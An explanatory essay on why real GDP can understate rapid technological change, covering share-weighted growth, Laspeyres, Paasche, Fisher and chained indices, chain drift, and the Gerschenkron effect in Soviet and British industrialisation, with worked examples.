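# Why real GDP can understate radical technological transformation

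## How real GDP growth is calculated

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces for final use in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes from this total, so it grows only when quantities grow. When economists or journalists say "growth" without specifying, they nearly always mean growth in real GDP.

By that measure, the United States has grown steadily but rather modestly, given how much its technology changed. *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, FRED, puts annual output at about $3.5 trillion in 1960 and $23.85 trillion in 2025, both in 2017 dollars. Output therefore grew 6.8-fold, or about 3% a year. Over the same 65 years, the computing power that a dollar buys rose by many orders of magnitude, but this is hard to see in the growth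 figures. Output rose by about 4.6% a year between early 1996 and early 2000, the best years of the first internet boom, compared with 5.9% a year between early 1962 and early 1966, when very few people had seen a computer.

Nominal GDP values a year's output at that year's prices. It counts only final goods, such as the bread a family buys, and leaves out the flour the baker bought because the price of the bread already includes it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, says in its handbook, *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2010), that an accurate measure includes all production for final use and none for intermediate use. To convert nominal GDP to real GDP, statisticians divide spending on each category by a price index for that category, called the deflator. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), spending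 on apples rises 150%, from $2.00 to $5.00, while the price rises from 20 to 25 cents. Dividing spending by price shows that the quantity doubled, from 10 apples to 20. Quality adjustment extends this method to goods that improve. If this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but is worth twice as much to buyers, the deflator should fall by half, and the real output of laptops should double even if the number sold stays the same.

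### Expenditure shares as weights

Apples alone are easy. An economy also produces haircuts, hospital stays and server racks, and these have no common unit except money. Real GDP growth therefore averages the growth rates of all the goods, and weights each by its expenditure share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here g is real growth, g₁ is the growth rate of the quantity of good 1, s₁ is that good's share of expenditure, and so on for all n goods. The formula follows from holding prices fixed while quantities grow slightly. The extra output of each good is worth its price times the extra units. Dividing the total value of this extra output by total spending gives the sum of the goods' growth rates, each multiplied by its expenditure share. For example, if a good accounts for 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to the total (Philip Trammell,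 *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, 2026). The formula is exact only for very small changes, so for a whole year BEA uses an index that draws its weights from both the earlier and the later year.

In a hypothetical economy with three goods, people spend 60% of their money on housing, 38% on food and 2% on computing. The quantity of housing grows 1% a year, food 2% and computing 50%. Weighting each rate by its share of spending gives average growth of 2.36%, while a plain average of the three rates would be nearly 18%.

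If the price of computing falls by 40% a year and buyers purchase 50% more of it each year, spending on it falls by 10% a year, because 1.5 times the quantity at 0.6 times the price is 0.9 times the spending. If spending on housing and food stays flat, computing's share of spending drops from 2% to about 0.5% in thirteen years.

| Good | Quantity growth per year | Share at the start | Contribution to growth | Share after 13 years | Contribution to growth |
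|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1% | 60% | 0.60 points | 61% | 0.61 points |
| Food | 2% | 38% | 0.76 points | 38.5% | 0.77 points |
| Computing | 50% | 2% | 1.00 point | 0.5% | 0.25 points |
| Total | | 100% | 2.36% | 100% | 1.63% |

By then this economy produces almost two hundred times as much computing as it did at the start, and output growth hasn't slowed for any of the three goods, but measured growth has fallen by nearly a third. If buyers had doubled their purchases of computing each year in response to the same fall in price, spending on it would have risen by a fifth annually and measured growth would have sped up. Whether measured growth speeds up or slows down therefore depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices, as well as on how fast the technology improves.

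The shares in the formula must be calculated from spending at each period's own prices, not from the real output figures that BEA publishes in "chained 2017 dollars". BEA warns against using chained-dollar levels to judge a sector's importance, particularly for computers, because they overstate the contribution to growth of a sector whose output grows quickly and whose prices drop sharply.

### What a price measures

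Weighting by expenditure means weighting by price, which reflects what buyers will pay for one more unit rather than what all the units together are worth to them.

Suppose a reader would pay $40 for her first book of the month, $25 for a second, $10 for a third, $5 for a fourth and $2 for a fifth. At a price of $10, she buys three books and spends $30, though they are worth $75 to her. If the price falls to $2, she buys five books and spends $10, and they are worth $82 to her. Her spending has fallen by two thirds even though the total value she gets from books has risen. Spending is a poor measure of how much books matter to her because it depends on the price, which matches the value of the last book she buys. That value fell from $10 to $2, while the value of each of the first three books stayed the same.

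Prices are the right weights for small increases in output, because they reflect the value of one more unit. Large increases are harder to value. The reader's two extra books count for $20 at the old price and $4 at the new price, but they are worth $7 to her. An index that followed the price as it fell, and valued each extra book at the price at which she first chose to buy it, would give $7. Agencies measure growth quarterly or yearly, so they have to use a value between $4 and $20.

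These small additions sum to a sensible measure of how well off people are if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, which means that people divide their budget in the same proportions at every income level. If a household with $30,000 spends a tenth of it on food, a household with $3 million also spends a tenth on food, and buys a hundred times as much of everything. Trammell explains that consumers who shop sensibly buy each good up to the point where the ratio of any two prices equals the ratio of what one more unit of each is worth to them. With shared homothetic preferences, a 1% rise in the quantity of a good then raises well-being by 1% times the good's share of spending, so 1% more food raises well-being by 0.1%. The weighted sum of growth rates is therefore the growth rate of an index of well-being. More real consumption is always better, and the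 order of events makes no difference, so 1% growth from one good followed by 2% from another comes to about 3%, as does the reverse.

In reality, people divide their spending in different proportions as their incomes change. As Trammell notes, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. When proportions change with income, real GDP doesn't have to track well-being, and its total can depend on the order in which the output of different goods grew. Trammell still thinks that higher real GDP goes with greater prosperity across countries at one time, and within a country over both short and long periods. But he doubts that this holds when comparing different possible courses of technology.

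### Four claims about modest growth

People who say that GDP understates a technological transformation may mean any of four things, and people often switch between them when arguing. The four claims involve different mechanisms, so evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

One claim is that a good's weight shrinks as it gets cheaper, as happened to computing in the table. Wentworth's *What do GDP growth curves really mean* (2021), a post that many later discussions of AI and growth take up, concludes from this that real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised. This can happen without any statistical error and without one sector holding back another. It does require the good's share of spending to fall, which can be checked in spending data. If the price collapses and the share holds steady or rises, the claim fails for that good. Recalculating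 growth with an earlier year's prices shows how much the change in weights has mattered.

A different claim, about production, is that slow sectors limit growth. If a house needs both design and bricklaying, and software makes the design nearly free, the number of houses built still depends on the bricklayers. Jones and Tonetti build a growth model around such "weak links" and find that automation does speed up growth, but remarkably slowly, because output remains constrained by the tasks that slowly improving human labour still performs. How tight this constraint is depends on how easily the fast tasks can substitute for the slow ones. Jones and Tonetti put that substitutability well below the level at which abundance in one task makes up for scarcity in another.

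The two claims are easy to confuse in the data because both predict that slow-improving sectors will take up a growing share of total spending. They differ in the quantities people actually have. If only the weights have shrunk, people really do have two hundred times the computing, even though it counts for little in the index, whereas if the slow sector is a bottleneck, the extra houses do not exist. Coey (2025) therefore regards stagnant aggregate growth as mostly a distraction. He argues that it is compatible with a radical transformation of broad sectors and correspondingly large gains in living standards, so we should ask how much productivity rises in each sector. This seems right, but it leaves open how large those gains are when the slow sector supplies something people badly want more of.

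Another claim is that new goods can lower real GDP growth by changing the average growth rate across goods. Suppose an economy produces only food, and food grows by 5% a year. Someone invents a new kind of entertainment whose quantity, once established, grows by 1% a year, and people come to spend half their money on it. Growth falls to 3%, even though everyone has as much food as before, growing as quickly as before, and the entertainment as well. Trammell distinguishes this from the better-known complaint that agencies ignore what the first units of a new product are worth to buyers when it arrives at a low price or for free. Surveys that ask people how much money would persuade them to give up a product can in principle correct that omission, but they cannot correct the lower average, since no figure in the example is wrong. Evidence for the claim would be that the quantities of recently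 invented goods grow more slowly than those of older ones, which was obviously not the case for semiconductors.

The last claim is that deflators are wrong because they miss quality gains. BEA concedes that no method is perfect in every situation. The traditional approach follows the price of exactly the same model from one period to the next. It works well for standardised products but less well when models, quality and market shares change rapidly, as they do for most new technology. For such goods the agencies use other techniques, including hedonic regression, which estimates from market data how much each characteristic adds to a product's price and uses the result to hold quality constant. One can test the claim by building a better price index for the product and comparing it with the official one.

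An error in a price deflator affects measured GDP growth in proportion to the good's share of spending. If the deflator for computing misses a price fall of ten percentage points a year, and computing is 2% of spending, GDP growth is understated by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Mismeasurement could hide a great acceleration only if statistical agencies were badly wrong about the prices of goods that make up a large share of spending.

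Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider whether mismeasurement could conceal growth of 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive". They list ways this could happen, such as delays in adding new products to the statistics and surveys too infrequent to catch a short burst of growth. They judge it unlikely, mainly because the errors would have to be large and predictable in advance, and competent agencies would have to fail to correct them. This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on faulty deflators. It does not apply to the arguments from shrinking weights or new goods, because an agency that recorded every price and quality improvement perfectly would still publish the same modest figure.

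## Fixed-base and chained indices and the goods that get cheaper

The share-weighted growth formula is exact only for very small changes, and over a year both prices and shares move. Over a decade, the price of a fast-improving good can fall by 99.9%, and anyone comparing output at the start and end has to choose which prices to use. The choice makes no difference if all prices change in the same proportion, but if one good gets far cheaper than the rest, the same change in output can be measured as a doubling or a 32-fold increase, depending on the prices used.

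### The index formulas

A quantity index measures how much output has grown between two periods, with 1 meaning no change. Let p₀ and q₀ be the price and quantity of a good in the first period, p₁ and q₁ its price and quantity in the second, and Σ the sum over all goods. The Laspeyres index values the output of both periods at first-period prices:

L = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀

The Paasche index uses second-period prices instead:

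P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀

Neither has the better claim. Someone looking forward from the first period would naturally use the prices she knows, and so would someone looking back from the second. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter for the manual that statistical offices around the world follow, presents the Fisher index as the most suitable compromise. It is the geometric mean of the other two:

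F = √(L × P)

The Törnqvist index takes a different route to a compromise. It averages the goods' logarithmic growth rates, and weights each by the mean of the good's expenditure shares in the two periods, s₀ and s₁:

ln T = Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(q₁/q₀)

This is the share-weighted formula, adapted to periods long enough for the shares to change. According to the United Nations chapter, the Fisher and Törnqvist results should differ very little. The Fisher index has a further advantage for accountants, because a Fisher price index multiplied by a Fisher quantity index gives exactly the change in money spending. Landefeld and Parker (1997) mention this advantage in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*.

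All four formulas work for any two periods, however far apart. A fixed-base index applies the prices of one chosen year to every year in the series. A chained index compares only neighbouring years, each time with fresh prices, and multiplies the results:

Q(0→10) = F(0→1) × F(1→2) × … × F(9→10)

BEA calculates a Fisher index for each pair of adjacent periods and multiplies these links together, starting from 100 (Moulton 2003, *Working with Chain-type Aggregates*). If output grows 3% in one year and 2% in the next, the chained index rises from 100 to 100 × 1.03 × 1.02, or about 105.1.

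### Computation and care

Suppose an economy produces only computation and care. In year 0, people buy 50 units of each at $1 per unit. The price of computation then halves every year, so by year 10 a unit costs 1/1024 of a dollar, or about a tenth of a cent. Care still costs $1. People now buy 3,103 units of computation and 97 units of care, still spending $100 in total.

| Index | Calculation | Output in year 10 as a multiple of year 0 |
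|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (year-0 prices) | (3,103 + 97) / (50 + 50) | 32 |
| Paasche (year-10 prices) | (3.03 + 97) / (0.05 + 50) | 2 |
| Direct Fisher | √(32 × 2) | 8 |
| Direct Törnqvist | 62-fold growth weighted 26.5%, 1.94-fold growth weighted 73.5% | 4.9 |
| Annually chained Fisher | Ten yearly links multiplied together | 3.8 |

At year-0 prices, a unit of computation is worth as much as a unit of care, so the 3,053 extra units of computation account for nearly all of the measured growth, and the 47 extra units of care add little. At year-10 prices, all 3,103 units of computation are worth $3.03, so the index almost entirely reflects care, which rose from 50 units to 97. When buyers respond to prices, early prices generally give the larger growth figure, because people buy more of the goods that have become cheaper, and early prices give those goods more weight. For the same reason,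 estimates of Soviet industrial growth depended heavily on which year's prices economists used.

The direct Fisher index is 8, the geometric mean of 2 and 32, while the direct Törnqvist index is only 4.9, so the two compromise formulas can differ widely when a price falls a thousandfold. They give close results only over short steps, when prices and shares change less. Neither direct index uses information about the years in between.

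Calculating the chained figure requires knowing what people bought as the price fell. In this example, each time the price of computation halves, people buy about 41% more computation relative to care, and total spending stays at $100.

| Year | Price of computation | Computation bought | Care bought | Computation's share of spending | Output growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
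| 0 | $1 | 50 | 50 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 1/2 | 83 | 59 | 41% | 37% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 481 | 85 | 15% | 13% |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 3,103 | 97 | 3% | 2.6% |

The chained index gives less than half the growth of the direct Fisher index because most of the extra computation arrived after it had become cheap. In the tenth year alone, people added 936 units, nearly a third of the final total. At the prices of years 9 and 10, these were worth between $0.91 and $1.83, in an economy where total spending is $100. The direct Fisher index partly values all those units at the original price of $1, though nobody would have bought the three-thousandth unit for anything like that much. In the chain, the $1 price affects only the first year's growth, when people added 33 units. The chain therefore values the extra units at the falling price, much as in the example of the reader's extra books. Chaining more often than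 once a year would change the result little, since it settles at 3.76 with infinitely short steps.

Chaining also makes the choice between Laspeyres and Paasche much less important. The direct Laspeyres result is 16 times the direct Paasche result. With annual chaining, Laspeyres gives 4.5 and Paasche 3.2, a ratio of 1.4. According to the United Nations chapter, chaining should narrow the gap whenever prices and quantities move steadily in one direction, as they do here.

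The chained figure of 3.8 is specific to this pattern of purchases. It would have been different if buyers had responded more or less strongly to the falling price.

### Why the United States changed its method

From about the Second World War until 1996, BEA published fixed-base GDP. The method was simple, and its totals equalled the sum of their parts. *Chain-weighting* (Steindel, 1995), an article the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published just before the change, illustrates the method's weakness with a factory that makes widgets but could make computers with the same materials and labour. In 1987 a computer costs more than a widget, but by 1995 they cost the same. If the owner switches the factory to computers in 1995, the value of its output stays the same at 1995 prices, but real GDP measured at 1987 prices rises.

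Many factories and buyers were switching towards computers. In the mid-1980s, BEA began measuring computer prices by the hedonic method, which showed enormous falls in the price of computing power. On Steindel's figures, the price index for office, computing and accounting machinery fell by an average of 11% a year between 1985 and 1995, while real business spending on such machinery grew by 20.9% a year. An index at old prices therefore gave this category more weight each year.

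Growth rates therefore depended on the base year, sometimes absurdly. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, recalculated American growth in 1998 at four sets of prices:

| Prices used | Real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

The quantities are the same in every row. Computing power was so expensive in 1970 that, at 1970 prices, the computers of 1998 make up a vast part of output. If anything, Whelan's figures understate the pattern, because he used fewer categories of goods than BEA did. With 1992 prices, he got 5.5% for 1998, while BEA's more detailed calculation gave 6.6%.

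BEA updated its old weights by moving the base year forward about every five years, revising the whole history of growth each time. Steindel reports that the move from 1982 to 1987 prices cut measured growth for 1982–88 by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year. Some economists thought the decline in American saving had reduced growth by about as much during the 1980s. Later revisions would have been larger. Whelan's figures for 1990 and 1995 prices imply that another routine update would have cut measured growth in 1998 by about two percentage points. Anyone who understood the method could have predicted that the revision would be downward.

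Computers were the most dramatic case, but Landefeld and Parker recall in *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts* (1995) that swings in energy and food prices had already made the choice of weights matter in some earlier periods. A fixed base also distorts growth in the years before it, usually in the opposite direction from the years after it. Goods that have since become cheap get too little weight in the period when they were expensive and growing, so growth looks too slow. According to the San Francisco Fed, American manufacturing grew by 1.7% a year between 1977 and 1987 at fixed 1987 prices, compared with 2.7% on the chained measure. Landefeld and Parker estimate that comparisons with earlier postwar expansions may have exaggerated the relative strength of the 1990s expansion by roughly a percentage point.

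The base year can determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. Steindel describes an economy that makes potato chips and computers. Every five years, computer production doubles and the price of a computer halves, while the output and price of chips rise slowly. At 1977 prices, growth over three successive five-year periods is 40%, 52% and 66%. A simplified chained measure gives 33%, 27% and 23%. The fixed-base series accelerates because computers, still valued at $10,000 each, come to dominate the total, whereas the chained series slows because computers take a shrinking share of spending.

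Critics at the time argued that the change would hide a high-tech growth spurt. They also thought BEA was fixing a technicality while it continued to make a more serious error, overstating inflation, and so understating growth, within individual sectors. Steindel answered that there was surprisingly little quantitative evidence of such a spurt, and that moving the base year to 1992 would have lowered recent growth anyway. His second point is stronger. If deflators miss quality improvements, the remedy is better deflators, because valuing computers at a price buyers stopped paying years ago might offset the error in one year and exceed it several times over in another.

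BEA introduced annually chained Fisher indices in its 1996 comprehensive revision of the accounts. Computers still contributed to growth under the new method. Whelan calculates that real computer output grew by 60% a year over 1996–98 and added 0.6 percentage points a year to GDP growth, about a sixth of the total.

### International practice

The international standard for compiling GDP is the System of National Accounts (SNA). According to the IMF's 2017 manual on quarterly accounts, the 2008 edition of the SNA recommended the Fisher and Törnqvist formulas and accepted Laspeyres quantity indices as an alternative. According to the manual, annual chaining is better than a fixed base because it keeps the weights current and avoids the large revisions that come with a new base year every five or ten years.

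The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the *System of National Accounts 2025* on 10 June 2025. It keeps the theoretical framework of the 2008 edition, and the draft of its chapter on prices again recommends chaining annual data. The draft allows both Laspeyres and Fisher links. A Fisher link treats the two years evenly and works better when prices fluctuate, but a Laspeyres link needs weights only from the earlier year, so statistical offices can publish sooner.

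Members of the European Union chain Laspeyres quantity indices each year, while Canada and the United States chain Fisher indices. In the economy of computation and care, a European statistical office would report average growth of 16.2% a year, and an American one 14.3%. Relative prices rarely change this sharply across a whole economy, so the gap should be much smaller for real countries.

### What chained dollars mean

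An index number such as 381 is awkward to use in a budget or a forecast, so BEA also publishes its results in dollars. It starts with actual spending in a reference year and uses the growth rates of the chained index to calculate figures for earlier and later years. American GDP for 1960 in "chained 2017 dollars" is GDP for 2017 in ordinary dollars, divided by the ratio of the 2017 index to the 1960 index.

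Chained GDP values computing in 1985 at the prices of 1984, 1985 and 1986, so computing had a small weight only to the extent that people at the time spent little on it. Many people instead take the label to mean that statisticians have revalued the output of 1960 at 2017 prices. Under that method, the growth of computing in the 1980s and 1990s would have counted for next to nothing, because the computers of those decades would be almost worthless at 2017 prices. The argument that GDP misses a technology because it values everything at today's low prices applies to the Paasche calculation, which gave 2 in the example, and not to chained GDP, which gave 3.8.

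The example also shows that, for a single good, the chained-dollar figure is the quantity multiplied by the good's price in the reference year.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In year-0 dollars** | | | |
| Computation | 50 | 3,103 | 62-fold |
| Care | 50 | 97 | 1.9-fold |
| Sum of the two | 100 | 3,200 | 32-fold |
| Chained GDP | 100 | 381 | 3.8-fold |
| **In year-10 dollars** | | | |
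| Computation | 0.05 | 3.03 | 62-fold |
| Care | 50 | 97 | 1.9-fold |
| Sum of the two | 50 | 100 | 2-fold |
| Chained GDP | 26 | 100 | 3.8-fold |

Moving the reference year from 0 to 10 changes the levels of computation and of chained GDP, but not the growth of chained GDP or of either good, because it multiplies each series by a constant. For care the constant is 1, because its price is $1 in both years. By contrast, a new base year for a fixed-base index replaces the weights and so changes growth itself. In the table this affects only the plain sum, which grows 32-fold or 2-fold depending on which year's prices are used. BEA can still revise chained growth rates when it has new source data or better deflators.

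The components of chained GDP, however, don't add up to the total. In year-0 dollars, computation in year 10 comes to 3,103 while the whole of GDP is 381, so one part appears eight times as large as the whole. Components add up when they and the total are valued at the same set of prices, but a chained index uses new prices at every link. According to the United Nations chapter, a single link is enough to destroy additivity. The sum of the parts usually exceeds the total both before and after the reference year, and the gap widens with distance from that year. Whelan added up the 24 published categories of American equipment investment in chained 1992 dollars. Their sum matched the official total in 1992 but exceeded it by 15% in 1998 and 46% in 1960.

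Subtracting one chained series from another, or dividing one by another, can badly misstate a technology's importance. In Whelan's example, an analyst subtracts real computer output from real GDP and concludes that the rest of the American economy grew by only 2.1% a year over 1996–98. The correct figure is 3.2%, compared with 3.8% for the whole economy. Similarly, the ratio of information-processing equipment to all equipment investment, in chained 1992 dollars, rose from 0.07 in 1970 to 0.50 in 1998, while its share of actual spending rose only from 22% to 34%.

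The error can also go in the opposite direction when the reference year comes long after the period being measured. Landefeld and Parker found that producers' durable equipment accounted for 10.1% of growth in the 1954–57 expansion when measured with a reference point in late 1955, but appears to account for only 6.2% in chained 1992 dollars. BEA also publishes each category's contribution to growth in percentage points, and these contributions do add up to total growth.

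### Chain drift

A chained index multiplies year-to-year changes together, so its final value can depend on the path that prices and quantities take between the first year and the last. Suppose a style of hat accounts for 1% of spending. It comes into fashion, and its price jumps so that it accounts for 10%. Over the next ten years, hatmakers raise production by 10% a year, and the price falls just enough to keep the share at 10%. When the hats go out of fashion, their price collapses and their share drops back to 1%. Over another ten years, production shrinks to its original level. The quantities of all other goods stay the same throughout.

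During the boom, hats add 1% a year to GDP, or 10.5% over the decade. During the decline, hat production falls by about 9.1% a year, but because hats now have a weight of only 1%, this takes just 0.9% off GDP over the decade. The chained index ends up about 9.5% higher, although people have the same quantities of everything as at the start. A direct comparison of the first and last years, on any of the four formulas, would show no growth. Economists call this chain drift. If hats had expanded at the 1% share and contracted at the 10% share, the index would instead have ended about 8% below its starting level.

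The 9.5% figure assumes Laspeyres links, which weight each year's growth by the shares at the start of the year. Fisher links, which treat the start and end of the year equally, would barely reduce the drift, to 9.0%. The drift comes from the change in taste, which made the price of hats at a given level of production different when production was rising than when it was falling.

Laspeyres links cause a different kind of drift even when tastes stay the same. Suppose the economy of computation and care retraced its path, with the price of computation doubling each year until it reached $1 again and people making the same purchases in reverse order. A chained Fisher index would return to 1, because each link on the way back would exactly undo its counterpart on the way out. A chained Laspeyres index would rise by a factor of 4.5 on the way out, fall by a factor of only 3.2 on the way back,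 and end 38% too high.

The United Nations chapter warns that chaining gives worse results than a direct comparison when prices and quantities fluctuate and later reverse. It strongly advises against chaining monthly or quarterly data without first adjusting for the seasons, because the price and supply of goods such as strawberries rise and fall every year. It still recommends chaining annual data, because the forces behind long-run price changes, such as technical progress and rising incomes, rarely reverse.

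That seems right for computing, which has not become expensive again. Even the fashion for hats, which accounts for a tenth of all spending at its peak, adds less than half a percentage point a year to growth over the two decades. Drift of this size would matter in a careful comparison of living standards, but it is too small to hide a technological revolution or be mistaken for one.

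## The Gerschenkron effect in rapid industrialisations

According to official Soviet statistics, national income was more than eight times as high in 1950 as in 1928, and industrial production more than eleven times. Western economists who recalculated the figures mostly put national income at two to three times its 1928 level and industrial production at three to seven times (Harrison 2000, *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*). Faults in the Soviet data explain part of the difference. But a large gap would have remained even with accurate data, because the official series used 1926/27 prices, from before the country industrialised, and many of the Western estimates used later prices.

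### Gerschenkron's two studies

Soviet planners introduced the 1926/27 prices for the first five-year plan. They set many factory quotas in rubles and valued everything a factory made at these fixed prices, so that it could not meet its quota by raising prices instead of output. The official growth figures came from the same calculations, so they were roughly a fixed-base index with a very early base year.

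The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron examined these figures in a 1947 article, "The Soviet Indices of Industrial Production". He did not think Soviet statisticians had invented their numbers, so he looked for the source of the exaggeration in the 1926/27 prices.

His next study, *A dollar index of Soviet machinery output, 1927-28 to 1937* (Gerschenkron, 1951), valued Soviet machinery at 1939 American prices instead of ruble prices. On this measure, output grew 5.25-fold between 1927/28 and 1937, compared with 11-fold in the official series.

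American prices have a bias of their own, because by 1939 the United States had long made machinery cheaply and in bulk. Gerschenkron also measured the growth of American machinery output between 1899 and 1939. Dikhanov (1999), in *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*, reports that output grew 15.4-fold at 1899 prices, or 7.1% a year, but only about twofold at 1939 prices, or 1.7% a year. Because the data are American, communist book-keeping cannot explain the gap. Earlier prices tend to give higher growth, which economists now call the Gerschenkron effect.

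Averaging the two results with a Fisher index would put American growth at 5.5-fold. Gerschenkron thought there was "nothing meaningful" about such an average, and that economists should accept the difference between the two price systems instead of disguising it. His objection is persuasive for a direct comparison across forty years, but much less so for the annual Fisher links in today's American GDP, because the two results that each link averages are usually close.

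Richard Moorsteen later measured Soviet civilian machinery at three sets of ruble prices, using 191 representative products. The growth multiples below follow from his index numbers, which Harrison reproduces:

| Prices used | 1928–37 | 1937–55 | 1928–55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 17.9 | 3.4 | 61 |
| 1937 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 31 |
| 1955 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 18 |

At 1955 ruble prices, growth to 1937 is 5.5-fold, close to Gerschenkron's 5.25-fold at American prices. The choice of prices makes a very large difference to measured growth in the first nine years and hardly any in the next eighteen. Harrison explains that the most intensive structural change was over by 1937. A long period between two dates produces a large Gerschenkron effect only if relative prices and the mix of output also change a great deal.

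### Bergson's national income estimates

Machinery is only one part of an economy, and it changes more than most. Abram Bergson, who led much of the American research on Soviet national income, estimated the growth of the whole Soviet economy. Soviet prices included heavy sales taxes and official profits that bore little relation to costs, so he valued goods at "factor cost", roughly the cost of the labour and capital used to make them.

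Between 1928 and 1937, Soviet national income grew 2.75-fold at 1928 factor cost, or 11.9% a year. At 1937 factor cost it grew 1.62-fold, or 5.5% a year. Growth was almost the same at 1950 factor cost (1.60-fold), which indicates that most of the change in relative costs happened before 1937.

Bergson published the estimates side by side but used later-year costs to judge the Soviet system. According to Rosefielde (2003), in *Tea Leaves and Productivity*, Bergson concluded in 1963 that the system was inherently inferior, mainly because he found that output had grown more slowly than the labour and capital used to produce it. That calculation covered 1928–58 and used 1937 and 1955 factor costs. Using 1928 costs would have raised estimated output growth for the first nine years by more than six percentage points a year.

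### Why early prices give higher growth

Soviet tractors and motor vehicles are the most extreme example of this mechanism. Their prices fell by more than half between 1928 and 1937, according to Moorsteen's figures, while their share of the value of machinery production rose from 1% to 37%. Factories that moved from small batches to mass production could make each tractor far more cheaply, and planners wanted as many tractors as they could get. Each additional tractor therefore adds much more to measured output at 1928 prices, which reflect the cost of small-batch production, than at 1937 prices.

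The statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz worked out in 1923 exactly how large the gap must be. Stuvel (1989), in *Von Bortkiewicz Formulae*, ranks this among the most remarkable achievements of index-number theory. For each good, take the ratio of its later quantity to its earlier quantity, and do the same for its price. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of ratios. Let v_q be the standard deviation of the quantity ratios divided by their mean, and v_p the same measure for the price ratios, with every good weighted by its share of first-period spending. If L is the Laspeyres quantity index, at early prices, and P the Paasche index, at late prices, then:

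P / L = 1 + r × v_q × v_p

The formula follows from the definition of covariance as the mean of the products minus the product of the means. The weighted mean of the quantity ratios is L, and the weighted mean of the price ratios is the Laspeyres price index. The weighted mean of the products of each good's two ratios is the growth factor of total money spending, which equals P times that price index. The covariance is therefore (P − L) times the price index, and dividing it by L times the price index gives the formula.

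Italian engineering is a convenient example because it had only two main branches, new production and maintenance. Fenoaltea (2019), in *Of economics and statistics*, estimates that between 1871 and 1911 new production grew 10.4-fold, while maintenance, which workers still did by hand, grew only 1.6-fold. New production accounted for 45% of the industry's value in 1871, and its unit value fell by about 72% relative to maintenance over the period. These figures give v_q = 0.79 and v_p = 0.53. Because there are only two branches and the faster-growing one became relatively cheaper, r is −1, so P / L is 1 − 0.79 × 0.53, or 0.58. The industry grew 5.56-fold at 1871 prices and 3.23-fold at 1911 prices, which gives the same ratio.

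Under this formula, the two indices agree if all prices change in the same proportion (v_p = 0), if all quantities do (v_q = 0), or if price and quantity changes are uncorrelated, however large the changes are.

If r is positive, late prices give the higher growth. This happens when demand drives the change and producers can expand only at rising cost. Suppose an economy spends half its money on grain and half on steel. War breaks out, and the output and price of steel both double while those of grain stay the same. Growth is 50% at pre-war prices and 67% at wartime prices. In a long industrialisation, falling costs usually outweigh such surges in demand, so r is usually negative.

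### Comparisons between countries

The same effect appears when economists compare two countries in a single year. Countries tend to produce more of the goods that are relatively cheap at home, and those goods count for more when valued at another country's prices. Soviet output therefore looks larger relative to American output when both are valued at American prices rather than Soviet ones.

Dikhanov illustrates the size of this effect with an estimate by Goskomstat, the Soviet statistical agency, which used American prices and put Soviet gross national product at 58% of the American level in 1987. To estimate the ratio at Soviet prices, he used a 1990 comparison of the Soviet Union with Austria, in which the ratio of Soviet to Austrian output was only 0.617 times as high at Soviet prices as at Austrian prices. On that basis, Soviet output would have been about 36% of the American level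 at Soviet prices and about 45.5% on a Fisher index. He suspected that the choice of prices made an even larger difference in the American comparison, because the Soviet Union and the United States differed more in income than the Soviet Union and Austria did.

### Cotton in the British Industrial Revolution

Britain industrialised much more slowly than the Soviet Union, but its cotton industry grew fast enough to create a similar problem. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output increased by about 2,200%, while iron output increased by 350% and most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. Wool, linen, milling, brewing, leather and other older trades still earned more than the industries with the new machines.

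An index of industrial production therefore depends heavily on cotton's weight. Suppose every other industry doubled its output over those 45 years. If cotton has a weight of 10% in 1770, total output grows 4.1-fold, or 3.2% a year. With a weight of 3%, it grows 2.6-fold, or 2.2% a year. The lower weight reduces the annual growth rate by nearly a third, even though each industry grows by the same amount in both cases.

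Walther Hoffmann's index, which historians had relied on since the 1950s, gave cotton a high weight. Harley (1982) built new indices in *British Industrialization Before 1841* and found that British industry had grown about a third more slowly in the decades around 1800 than previously estimated. Historians know more about the size of British industry at the end of the period than at the start, so slower growth implies a higher starting level. Harley concluded that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice as high as historians had assumed.

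Nicholas Crafts had reached similar conclusions about the whole economy, and he and Harley restated their joint view in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992). Their estimates imply that income per head rose by only about 65% between 1760 and 1860, or 0.5% a year. Later annual estimates in *British economic growth and the business cycle 1700 1850* are broadly consistent with theirs over the long run.

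Harley argued that Hoffmann had given cotton too much weight in measuring British growth, a mistake that better evidence about the industry's size can correct. Bergson's two sets of weights, by contrast, can both be correct, because each describes the costs of a different year. In both cases, the weight of a small, fast-growing industry largely determines how fast total output appears to grow.

### False reporting and the pricing of new products

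Critics of Soviet statistics often confused three problems: invented figures, excessive prices for new products, and the choice of an early base year. Gerschenkron and Bergson both rejected the idea that the central government made up its national totals. Bergson accepted that local officials falsified some reports, but argued that there was a limit to how much this could distort the totals. Rosefielde considers this defence overzealous and closer to a hunch than a proof.

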